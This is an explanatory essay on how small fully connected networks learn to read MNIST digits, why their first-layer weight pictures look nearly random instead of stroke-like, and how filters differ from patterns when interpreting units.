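# Why digit-recognising neural networks do not learn the features people expect, and why each training run learns its own

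## How a small network learns to read handwritten digits

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs for a set of labelled examples are mostly right, so nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output. The traditional first exercise is reading handwritten digits, in which the network takes a small picture of a digit and returns one of ten answers. Such a network can train in a few minutes on an ordinary computer and get about 96% of digits right. It is small enough that a person could print out every number in it.

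### The images

The usual material for the exercise is MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale images of single digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with the correct answer attached to every one. 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, explain that they made it from two older collections belonging to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one collection, high-school students wrote those in the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. The institute had intended the clean collection for training and the messy one for testing, which would have made any result depend on that choice. So LeCun and colleagues took half of each set from each collection, and made sure that no writer contributed to both the training and the test images. (The test set once had 60,000 images too. The other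 50,000 were lost until the reconstruction in *Cold Case* (2019), which gave researchers a way to check whether decades of experiments had over-fitted the 10,000 that everyone used.)

The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which gave the digits their grey edges. They then shifted each digit so that its centre of mass was in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. A network trained on MNIST therefore gets no examples of tiny digits or digits in a corner.

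Very simple methods can recognize most handwritten digits. Random guessing gets one image in ten right. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen guesses from only the overall darkness of each image and gets 2,225 of the 10,000 test images right. The first result LeCun and colleagues list is for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels for each digit and picks the largest total. It gets 88% right. The plainest networks with a layer of 300 units between the pixels and the answer reach about 95%, and the best entry on the list, a committee of 35 much more complex networks, gets only 0.23% wrong.

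### The network

*But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson in Grant Sanderson's online mathematics series 3Blue1Brown, describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, which hold brightness values from 0 to 1. The inputs feed into two hidden layers of 16 units each, where "hidden" means neither input nor output, and these lead to 10 outputs, one for each digit. Sanderson says the number 16 is fairly arbitrary and was chosen because it fitted on the screen. The network is fully connected, so every unit receives the values of all the units or pixels in the previous layer. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output.

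A unit (Sanderson and Nielsen both write "neuron") does one small calculation:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the incoming values, so n is 784 for a unit in the first hidden layer and 16 for any unit after that. The unit multiplies each value by a weight, w. A brighter pixel raises the unit's result if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The unit then adds the bias, b, to the weighted sum, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. The result, a, is the unit's activation. With a bias of −10, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 10 for the activation to exceed 0.5.

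The hidden layers would be pointless without the squeezing function σ. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a network without any σ would be equivalent to a linear classifier of the kind that gets 12% of the images wrong. The exact shape of the function matters less. Most newer networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged.

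The weights and biases are the adjustable numbers, and counting them takes one line per layer:

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 | 12,560 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 272 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Whole network | 12,960 | 42 | 13,002 |

More than 96% of the 13,002 numbers belong to the first hidden layer, where each weight goes with one particular pixel.

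A pathway is a chain of units and weights from an input to an output. In this network, a pathway can pass through any of the 16 units in the first hidden layer and then any of the 16 in the second, so 256 pathways, all operating at once, connect each pixel to each output.

### Training

Training begins with initialisation, when the program gives every weight and bias a random value. Nielsen's program, for instance, draws each value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network's outputs are meaningless at this stage.

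To improve the network's outputs, the program needs a measure of how wrong they are, called the loss (or "cost" in some texts). 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* calculates the loss for one image by subtracting the desired values from the ten outputs, squaring the differences and adding them up. The desired values are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Suppose an untrained network receives an image of a 2 and all ten outputs are 0.2. The output for 2 is off by 0.8 and the others by 0.2 each, so the loss is 0.64 + 9 × 0.04 = 1. Perfect outputs would give a loss of 0. The loss of the whole network is the average over all the training images.

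Training reduces the squared loss instead of directly increasing the number of images the network gets right, although that number is what people care about. As Nielsen explains, a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of correct images unchanged, so it can't be used to work out which way to move the weight. The same change nearly always shifts the squared loss a little.

The gradient collects those hints. It is a list of 13,002 rates, one for each weight and bias, each giving how fast the loss rises as that number rises while all the others stay put. In a gradient step the program moves every number against its own rate:

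new w = old w − η × (rate for w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step and has to be chosen with care. Nielsen trained a network with 100 hidden units at η = 3 and got 96.59% of the test images right. At η = 0.001, the same network got only about 21% right after 30 passes through the data. At η = 100, a network with 30 hidden units never did better than random guessing.

Computing the exact gradient for a single step requires running every training image through the network. To save time, the program shuffles the images, splits them into small batches, and takes one step per batch, using the average gradient over that batch as an estimate of the exact one. A complete pass through the images is called an epoch. Nielsen holds back 10,000 of the 60,000 training images and uses batches of 10, so an epoch contains 5,000 steps and his 30 epochs contain 150,000.

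One weight is enough to show what happens in a step. Take the weight between some unit in the second hidden layer and the output for the digit 2. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, derive the rate for such a weight on a single image:

rate = h × σ′(z) × 2(a − y)

In this formula h is the activation of the hidden unit and a that of the output unit, while y is the desired output. The middle factor is the slope of the sigmoid at the output unit's weighted sum z, and for the sigmoid it equals a(1 − a). (Nielsen puts a factor of ½ in front of his loss, which removes the 2.)

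Now suppose the batch contains ten images, one of them a 2, and the output for 2 is 0.2 on all of them. The hidden unit is strongly active on the 2 (h = 0.9) and barely active on the others (h = 0.1).

- On the image of the 2, the rate is 0.9 × 0.16 × 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.2304. The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the loss.
- On each of the other nine, the desired output is 0, and the rate is 0.1 × 0.16 × 2 × 0.2 = +0.0064.
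- The average over the batch is (−0.2304 + 9 × 0.0064) / 10, or about −0.017.

With a learning rate of 1, a weight of 0.500 moves to 0.517. The other 13,001 numbers change in the same step, each by its own amount. If the next batch contains no 2s and the activations stay roughly the same, the weight falls by about 0.006.

The weight grew because this hidden unit was already active on a 2. *What is backpropagation really doing?* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017) makes the general point that, for any one image, the largest adjustments go to the weights from the most active units. For weights further back, the program applies the same reasoning layer by layer, adding up the effects along every pathway by which a weight can influence the outputs. This procedure is called backpropagation. In the first hidden layer, a pixel's brightness takes the place of h, so an image in which a pixel has brightness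 0 does not change that pixel's 16 weights.

### Two runs of the same program

A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. It may have an everyday name, such as "a loop at the top", or it may be an unnamed pattern, such as bright pixels in two places and dark pixels in a third. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the activations of all its units on those inputs. For the first hidden layer and the MNIST test images, this is a table of numbers with 10,000 rows, one per image, and 16 columns, one per unit.

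The random choices in training come from a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking values. The same seed always produces the same stream. scikit-learn's *sklearn.neural network.MLPClassifier*, a reference page for a widely used Python library, describes a single setting that governs both the starting weights and biases and the sampling of the batches. Running Nielsen's program twice with different seeds changes two things:

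- the starting weights (and biases);
- the order of the examples, and with it which images share a batch.

The images, labels, layer sizes, learning rate and number of epochs stay the same. Some programs add a third source of chance by randomly altering the images during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that repeated runs produce the same network when all three sources are fixed. In practice, small rounding differences on some hardware can still make the runs differ. A program can give each source its own seed to vary one while holding the others fixed. The language-model training runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) use one seed for the initialisation and another for the order of the data.

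Different starting weights can lead to different end points because the loss has many valleys, and gradient steps only go downhill from where they begin. Some valleys may be lower than others, and the scikit-learn developers warn in *Neural network models (supervised)* that accuracy can vary with the initialisation. For small digit networks the variation usually seems to be modest. Sanderson's network gets about 96% of new images right. Nielsen's run with 30 hidden units peaked at 95.42%, and a network with 40 hidden units in scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* reached 95.3% after only eight epochs on less than a third of the images. The three accuracies are within about a percentage point of one another, even though the networks differ in much more than their starting weights.

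There is some evidence that accuracy varies between training runs. Nielsen reports the best of three runs, and readers who repeated his experiment with 100 hidden units told him of "quite some variation", with some runs doing quite a bit worse. He expects better training techniques to remove most of this variation. Longer training also seems to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs is 1.33% after one epoch and 0.45% for runs of four epochs. However, runs with similar accuracy can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neither the initialisation nor the order of the data affected accuracy on inputs like those in training, but both changed how the networks handled unfamiliar ones, often by 10% or more.

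A 74-line program with no instructions about what to look for in a digit reliably produces a network that reads digits well. How the network does this needs explaining. When Sanderson draws the first-layer weights as images in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, they look "almost random", with some loose patterns and hardly any strokes, although people tend to expect hidden units that respond to edges, lines and loops. Running the same program again with a new seed barely changes the accuracy but produces different hidden units.

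## The expectation of strokes and what the hidden units show

People naturally describe a 9 as a loop at the top with a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Nielsen's textbook uses this description to show how hard it is to write an ordinary program that reads digits, since any attempt to make the rule precise runs into exceptions. In 3Blue1Brown's first lesson on neural networks, Sanderson hopes that the hidden layers will detect such parts. Each unit in the first hidden layer would respond to a short edge at one place, and each unit in the second to a larger part, such as any roughly loop-shaped pattern near the top of the image. The output layer would then only need to learn which parts go with which digit. Sanderson gave his network two hidden layers with this in mind, and he leaves open whether the trained network works this way.

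The expectation rests on four premises:

1. People recognise digits by their parts.
2. Parts are an efficient way to tell digits apart.
3. A layered network can compute edges, then parts, then digits.
4. Training will find weights that do this.

People might recognise digits by parts that a network doesn't need, and a network with plenty of capacity to represent strokes might still learn something else.

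### The parts people use

There is good evidence that people identify letters by their parts. Some of it comes from the Bubbles technique, in which experimenters reveal only small random patches of each letter and work out which patches make a correct answer more likely. *Features for Identification of Uppercase and Lowercase Letters* applied the technique to the Arial typeface and found that line terminations, the places where a stroke ends, matter most. Fiset, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *The spatio-temporal dynamics of visual letter recognition*, had four readers identify 26,000 letters each and found that terminations and horizontal lines were the two most important kinds of feature. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stroke features in the Chinese character recognition*, found that native readers of Chinese rely on details such as hooks and dots, which mark where a stroke starts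 or ends. Readers became less accurate when the experimenters removed these endings.

A stroke ending is a part of a letter, so these results support the first premise, but the parts Nielsen and Sanderson name are loops and lines. Endings could well matter for digits too. For example, a 3 and an 8 differ mainly in whether the strokes on the left stop or join up. That is a guess, because the experiments used printed characters, not handwritten digits. They also measured which parts helped readers, and these may differ from the parts readers think they use.

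Denis Pelli, a psychologist at New York University, and his colleagues describe even simpler parts. In *Grouping in object recognition* (Pelli, Majaj and colleagues, 2009), they say that readers detect many simple features of a letter independently, using the same visual channels that detect a patch of stripes. Suchow and Pelli, in *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object*, cite an earlier finding that people need about seven such detections to identify a barely visible letter. The number was roughly the same for every traditional alphabet in the study, even though some were ten times as complex as others. Suchow and Pelli estimate that a very complex letter could have 70 features, in which case readers need only a small fraction of them.

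The features still have to line up for a letter to be easy to identify. Pelli and colleagues built letters out of small striped patches placed along the path of a pen, then tilted or shifted the patches so that the strokes looked wiggly. Wigglier letters were harder to identify, and the amount of wiggle predicted the difficulty no matter how they produced it. So people seem to use smooth strokes, although the experiment had only two observers, one of whom was an author.

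### Whether parts are efficient

In vision research, efficiency compares a person with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the evidence in a noisy image. If a person needs ten times as much contrast energy as the program to identify a letter, the person's efficiency is 10%.

By this measure, parts are a poor choice. Pelli and colleagues write that detecting each letter as a whole "would be much more efficient". In *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003) give the example of a pattern of light and dark stripes. People detect the stripes separately, so their efficiency falls in inverse proportion to the number of stripes.

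Suchow and Pelli measured how much efficiency an observer loses by detecting a letter's parts before identifying the letter. They made artificial letters out of striped patches, each in one of nine positions and tilted left or right, and asked people to identify faint letters from a set of eight. They also split the task in two, so that observers first decided which patches were present and then which letter those patches made up. The split cut the ideal observer's efficiency roughly in half, because a yes or no for each patch discards information about how strong the evidence was. In their simulations the loss was smaller, with at least 65% of the efficiency remaining for any number of parts. People did equally well with and without the split, which suggests that they normally take the two steps anyway.

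This weakens the second premise. People may use parts because human vision works that way, rather than because parts are the best method. A unit in the first hidden layer doesn't have this limitation, since it receives all 784 pixels at once. But parts may be more useful for handwriting than they were in these experiments, because the ideal observer is given the exact shape of every letter it could meet, while the exact shape of the next handwritten 4 is unknown.

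Parts could also be efficient because several digits can share them. One detector for a loop at the top could serve both the 8 and the 9. But MNIST doesn't require much sharing, because whole-digit templates already do well. ml4a, an online course in machine learning, shows the weights of a network with no hidden layer, where every pixel connects directly to the ten outputs. The weights for each output look like a blurry version of its digit. Those for the 0 are low in the centre, because ink there is evidence against a 0. This kind of linear classifier gets 88% of digits right on LeCun and colleagues' list. A small hidden layer adds seven percentage points, and detecting strokes may not be the best way to gain them.

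### Room for strokes in the network

A single unit can detect an edge. Sanderson explains how to build one by hand by giving positive weights to a short row of pixels, negative weights to the pixels just above and below, and zero to all the others. For example, the row could have five pixels with weights of +2, the ten neighbours could have weights of −1, and the bias could be −5.

- If only the five pixels in the row are fully bright, the total is 10 − 5 = 5 and the activation is 0.99.
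- If a thick blob covers all fifteen pixels, the total is 10 − 10 − 5 = −5 and the activation is 0.01.
- If the image is blank, the total is again −5 and the activation is 0.01.

The negative weights are what make this an edge detector. Without them, the unit would respond just as strongly to the blob.

This can take more units than a network has. A modest set of edge detectors might cover 4 orientations (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) at 16 positions, in a 4 by 4 grid over the image. That requires 4 × 16 = 64 units, but the first hidden layer of Sanderson's network has only 16, enough to cover all 4 orientations at only 4 positions, or a single orientation at all 16. The 40 units in scikit-learn's example are also too few, while the 100 hidden units in Nielsen's network are more than enough.

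The count rules out a full set of edge detectors in Sanderson's network, but it doesn't rule out strokes. Reading digits may not require every edge at every position. A first-layer unit could also respond directly to a long line or a whole loop, because it receives the whole image. Or each edge could correspond to a combination of activations across several units, so a person who inspected the units one at a time would not find it.

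Even if a larger network has room for strokes, that doesn't mean that training will produce them. In *Toward deep learning*, another part of his textbook, Nielsen imagines designing a face detector by hand. He splits the problem into smaller questions, such as whether there is an eye in the top left, and explicitly sets learning algorithms aside. If such a design works, suitable weights exist. But the loss depends only on the ten outputs, so training could end at any other weights with which the network classifies digits well. The only way to check the fourth premise is to look at trained networks.

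### Sanderson's trained network

Sanderson says that a few changes to the hidden layers can raise his network's accuracy from 96% to about 98%. To see what the first-layer units had learned, he drew each unit's 784 weights as a 28 by 28 image, with positive weights in blue and negative weights in red. An edge detector like the one above would appear as a short blue bar with red on both sides, in an otherwise empty square. None of the pictures he describes look like this. He calls them almost random, and mentions only "very loose patterns" in the middle of the image and, in 3Blue1Brown's written version of the lesson, "strange blobby shapes". When he asks whether the network does what he had hoped, he answers "not at all".

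The accuracy is a measurement, but "almost random" is Sanderson's judgement, by eye, of one trained network. He doesn't score how stroke-like each picture is, or compare the pictures with those from a second run. The weights can also mislead, because a unit's activation depends on how they combine with the pixels of real digits, which tend to be bright or dark together. A picture of the weights therefore can't test what a unit responds to, but Sanderson suggests a better test that can. Readers can draw a 3 on the lesson's web page, slowly extend it into an 8, and look for the first-layer units whose activations change as the answer flips.

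Sanderson gives several reasons for what he found. One is that training settled into a "happy little local minimum", a valley where the network reads most digits without having learned more general patterns. Another is that the training images were very uniform. He also points out that the training algorithm ignores which pixels are next to each other. This last reason seems the most relevant to strokes, because a stroke is a run of neighbouring pixels and such an algorithm has no built-in preference for them.

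The local-minimum explanation is less convincing if it means that training missed a better minimum, one where the network detects strokes. Sanderson offers no evidence that one exists. In 3Blue1Brown's video of the lesson, Lisha Li, who did her doctorate on the theory of deep learning, mentions a result for simplified networks which suggests that the local minima they reach tend to be equally good. If the same is true of digit networks, a network with stroke detectors might not have a lower loss than the one Sanderson trained.

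### The noise image

Sanderson also gave his network an image of random noise, and it confidently classified the image as a 5. The network classifies every image as some digit, so only its confidence is surprising. All ten outputs could have been close to 0, but the output for 5 was about as high as it would be for a real 5.

Other researchers have measured this kind of confidence, in networks whose last step is a softmax. The softmax turns the ten output totals Y₁ to Y₁₀ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

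softmax(Yᵢ) = exp(Yᵢ) / (exp(Y₁) + … + exp(Y₁₀))

A network that rated all ten digits equally likely would give each a value of 0.1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested a fully connected MNIST network, 256 units wide, on noise images, and the largest of the ten values averaged 0.91. A random real digit would still get a higher top value than a random noise image about 90% of the time. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) also shows random images that an ordinary MNIST network classified with confidence above 0.9.

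So Sanderson's network was probably typical in its confidence but not in its answer of 5. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), researchers gave a million noise images to a convolutional network, in which each unit receives only a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. The network classified most of the images as 8s.

Sanderson presents the noise image as further evidence that his network hasn't learned the patterns he hoped for. This is weak evidence, because anyone who knew the training setup could have predicted the result.

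No training image was noise, so training never lowered the network's outputs for noise. A network with perfect stroke detectors would have the same problem, because it would not have been trained on images without strokes either. Confidence on noise also depends on the type of unit. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, a retrained network with a different type of unit made no prediction for almost all of the random images.

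Sanderson concludes that his network can recognise digits but "has no idea how to draw them". The white-noise experiment suggests that this is too strong, at least for convolutional networks. When the researchers averaged all the noise images that their network had assigned to the same digit, the averages looked like digits to human viewers. The network also classified the averages correctly, except for the 8, which it took for a 2. Its answers to noise therefore depended on small chance resemblances between the noise and real digits.

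### Other networks

The scikit-learn example is a useful comparison because its code is public and runs in about seven seconds. It plots the weights of 16 of the 40 hidden units. When training stops, the network gets 98.6% of its training images right, about three points more than on the test images, and the loss is still falling. scikit-learn's developers say they kept the training short to save time and that longer training would give the weights "a much smoother spatial appearance", but they don't show the smoother pictures. If they are right, some of the randomness in a weight picture may come from stopping training early. Smoother weights could still look like blobs rather than strokes, though.

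The weight pictures in ml4a seem to contradict Sanderson's. In the course's digit network with a hidden layer of ten units, some of the pictures look like "pseudo-digits" and others like half loops, diagonal lines and holes. The output for 0 gives more weight to units with high weights around the outer rim, and the output for 1 to units with high weights in the middle. The difference could come from the size of the network, how long it trained, or the viewer, since a curved blob may look like half a loop to one person and like nothing in particular to another. Neither source includes a test that would show which explanation is right.

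*Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* takes a more systematic approach, with a network that reads letters. It applies factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns in many measurements, to the activations of the hidden units. Eight patterns account for 86% of the variation. One is strong for round letters such as G, O and Q. Another is strong for letters such as A, K, R, h and n, and the researchers interpret it as an n-shape in the lower half. Naming the patterns still takes interpretation, but the patterns themselves come from measured activations. They also involve many units, so they could be present even if no single unit's weights looked like a curve or an n.

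## Why a unit's weights do not picture what it detects

A unit's weights are the operation it applies to an image, and they can look quite different from the change in the image that goes with a higher activation. People tend to read a picture of the weights as a picture of what the unit detects, but Sanderson's almost random pictures do not necessarily mean that his units detect almost random specks. Some of the specks may also be starting values that training never altered.

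### When the weights do look like the best input

Guerzhoy (2016), in *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, gives the argument behind the common reading. Treat the image and the weights as two lists of 784 numbers each. The weighted sum is then

w · x = |w| × |x| × cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the lists (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and θ is the angle between them. Among images of the same length, the sum is largest when the angle is zero, which means that the image is a brighter or dimmer copy of the weights.

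A brighter image can produce a larger sum than one that matches the weights better. Suppose a unit has two input pixels with weights (0.6, 0.8). The image (0.3, 0.4) has the same proportions as the weights, and its sum is 0.5. The image (1, 0) looks much less like the weights, but its sum is 0.6 because it is brighter, with a length of 1 rather than 0.5. Guerzhoy therefore recommends rescaling all inputs to similar lengths. Sanderson's network receives brightness values without this rescaling, so a thick 0 has a much greater length than a thin 1.

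Weights can also be negative but brightness can't, so the image with the largest possible sum is white wherever the weight is positive and black everywhere else. For the hand-built edge detector in the previous section, that image is a bright bar on a black background, so the weights do picture what it detects. For a speckled set of weights, it is a scatter of white dots, which doesn't look like a handwritten digit. It is more useful to compare the digits that give a unit a high sum with those that give it a low one.

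### Filter and pattern

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, distinguish a unit's filter, which is its set of weights, from its pattern, which is the direction in which the input changes as the unit's output changes. They show the difference with a two-pixel image. A signal s, the quantity the unit should output, appears only in pixel 1. A distractor d, which carries no information about the signal, appears equally in both pixels. So pixel 1 has the value s + d and pixel 2 has the value d.

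Pixel 1 contains a signal s plus a distractor d, and pixel 2 contains only d. To return s whatever the value of d, the unit needs a weight of 1 on pixel 1 and a weight of −1 on pixel 2, which cancels d. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) illustrates this with a signal of 0.5 and a distractor of 0.1. The pixels are then 0.6 and 0.1, and the unit returns 0.5. Pixel 2 gets as strong a weight as pixel 1, although it contains no signal.

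Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues introduced this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), a paper for researchers who decode brain recordings. In their version, one channel picks up brain activity and a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who mistook the weights for a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

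To find the pattern, write each image as

x = a·y + r

Here y is the unit's weighted sum, a holds one number per pixel, and r is the remainder. If a captures everything in the image that rises and falls with y, the remainder has no covariance with y. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself.) Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives cov(x, y) = a·var(y), and so

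a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Four images are enough to try this out:

| Signal | Distractor | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unit's sum, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The variance of y is 0.09. Pixel 1's covariance with y is also 0.09, and pixel 2's is 0, because pixel 2 has the same two values whether or not the signal is there. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in pixel 1 alone.

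Kindermans and colleagues point out that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the distractor becomes twice as strong in pixel 2 as in pixel 1, the filter has to change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), although the signal is the same. If instead the distractor stays as it was and the signal also appears in pixel 2 at half strength, the filter becomes (2, −2), which has the same proportions as the original. Someone who saw only a picture of the weights would notice the change in the distractor but could easily miss the change in the signal.

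The useless pixel can even get the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes of data that differ only in the first of two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

A pixel's weight can also have the opposite sign to its value in the pattern. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible inside a pen stroke. If their weights are 1 and −0.8, the formula gives a pattern of (1.4, 0.5), so the second pixel tends to be brighter when the unit's sum is higher, despite its negative weight. That pixel would be red in a drawing of the weights but blue in a drawing of the pattern.

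The filter and the pattern have the same shape if the pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally. They can also match if the only disturbance is independent noise of equal strength in every pixel. No choice of weights can cancel that kind of noise, and the smallest weights that recover the signal point in the signal's direction. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are almost always correlated. The pixels in handwriting are correlated too, because a pen leaves ink on several neighbouring pixels at once.

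Kindermans and colleagues tested how much this matters in VGG-16, a large convolutional network that classifies photographs. They estimated each unit's signal, subtracted it from the input, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. The better the estimate, the less well the remainder predicts the output. In the first layer, an estimate based on the weights removed some of the information, so filters and patterns were similar there. In higher layers, it did little better than an estimate based on random directions.

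The first-layer result is somewhat reassuring for people who draw weight pictures, since those pictures all show first-layer units. But a first-layer unit in VGG-16 covers a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels, while one in a fully connected digit network covers the whole frame and has many more distractors to cancel. I expect a larger gap between filter and pattern in the digit network, but this is a guess from the theory, not a measurement.

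### Weights that training never touches

Pixels that are black in every training image also make the pictures speckled, independently of distractors. A black pixel contributes no change to its weights during training, so these pixels' weights keep their random starting values.

*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 MNIST images. At least 65 pixels are therefore blank in every training image, and they correspond to about 8% of each weight picture. Nielsen's network with 100 hidden units has at least 6,500 weights attached to these pixels, and his program does nothing to shrink their starting values.

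Many more pixels contain ink in only a few training images. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) notes that far more pixels stay the same across all or nearly all training images in MNIST than in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The 20 by 20 box around each digit leaves 384 pixels of margin, which contain ink only when centring pushes part of a lopsided digit into them. If a pixel contains ink in five images, its weights can change in at most five of the 5,000 steps in one of Nielsen's epochs.

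These pixels are near the edge of the frame, which fits Sanderson's description of loose patterns in the middle of otherwise random pictures. But starting values can survive in the middle too. Each gradient step changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training images in the batch, so without any other influence

trained weights = starting weights + a weighted sum of training images

Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every training image, and a unit's weights for them start at 0.8 and −0.5. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If training adds 0.4 to each, they end at 1.2 and −0.1, still 1.3 apart. The network would work just as well with any pair that adds up to 1.1, so the difference between the two weights comes only from their random starting values. If the pixels are almost always equally bright, training changes the difference only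 slowly.

Weight decay removes these remains. It adds a small constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If that factor is 0.999, a weight that gets no other updates falls below 1% of its starting value within 5,000 steps. *The staircase property* (2021) gives a short proof of the same effect for a weight whose input comes from a unit that always outputs zero. The gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to that weight is zero, so regularised training brings the weight to zero.

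*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares weight pictures from two ways of obtaining the weights of a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The first was ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The second was a sampling method that draws whole sets of weights at random, favouring sets that fit the training labels and are likely under a prior bell curve. Ordinary training gave a highly structured picture, with values near zero at the blank pixels. The sampled picture looked extremely noisy, much like a random draw from the bell curve. Yet averaging the predictions of the sampled networks gave competitive accuracy on ordinary test digits.

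So first-layer weights can look like random noise even in a network that reads digits well. Izmailov and colleagues traced this noise to directions in which the training images hardly vary, whether a single blank pixel or a fixed relation among many pixels. Along these directions, the sampled weights matched the random draw almost exactly, while ordinary training with the penalty brought the weights close to zero. The sampled weights didn't come from gradient steps, but they say that gradient training without explicit regularisation also leaves the weights of blank pixels at their initial values.

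The leftover starting weights do no harm on normal digits, but they can on other images. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the penalised network stayed accurate but the average of the sampled networks did not. This may be relevant to the noise image that Sanderson's network classified as a 5. Noise brightens the edge pixels that real digits leave black. If he trained without weight decay, part of every first-layer unit's sum on that image came from starting weights that had never changed.

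### Other ways to examine one unit

A program can run the test images through the network and sort them by one unit's activation. The top images are real digits, not patterns of dots that nobody writes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) does this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST and captions the rows of top images with phrases such as "lower round stroke" and "diagonal straight stroke". These rows are weak evidence that individual units detect strokes, because sorting the images by random combinations of units produced rows whose images had just as much in common. One of those rows was captioned "lower left loop".

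The experiment therefore doesn't single out individual units as the place to look for features, and it doesn't settle what the feature is. One of the rows is almost all 2s, and "a 2" would describe it as well as the researchers' caption about strokes. Images of the same digit share strokes whatever made the network group them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the viewer's judgement with a score, the average similarity of the top images to one another. That makes comparisons fairer, but a unit whose top images were all 2s would still score well.

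The images that activate a unit most strongly also leave out most of what it does. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), researchers commonly look at the top nine, which may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that activate the unit. Digits that activate it moderately never appear, although they may be far more numerous and matter more to the network's accuracy.

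Another method constructs an image by starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them to raise the unit's activation, while keeping the weights fixed. For a first-layer unit, this adds nothing to what the weights already show, because changing a pixel changes the activation at a rate proportional to that pixel's weight. If brightness must stay between 0 and 1, the procedure moves towards an image that is white at the positive weights and black elsewhere. In deeper layers the method can produce something new, but according to the survey, maximising the activation alone often gives "rubbish" images that resemble nothing. Researchers can add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but then some of what a viewer recognises comes from the constraints.

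The input that excites a unit most may not resemble the inputs that normally excite it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise. A search for that unit's optimal input may return a plain grey square, although the images that excite it in practice look like television static.

The pattern is a third option, and it takes little computation for a first-layer unit. The program computes the covariance of each pixel with the unit's sum over a few thousand digits and draws the 784 results as an image. But a pattern shows which pixels vary with the activation, not which pixels cause it. In the example with weights 1 and −0.8, the second pixel is brighter when the sum is high, yet brightening that pixel alone would lower the sum. Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern is only as correct as the model it comes from. For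 a hidden unit, that means the pattern describes whatever the unit responds to, whether or not that response is useful.

A unit with a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative sum, so its weights only have to cancel the distractors that occur when the sum is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern from the images with a positive sum and another from the rest, which worked better than a single pattern in VGG-16's fully connected layers. Schwarzenberg and Castle found that this method also works for the two-pixel problem in a small ReLU network, where a hidden unit with weights (−1, 1) had a pattern of about (−1, 0). But when they used patterns to divide credit for an output among the pixels, pixel 1 got no credit where the network's output had levelled off, although the signal in pixel 1 had produced that output.

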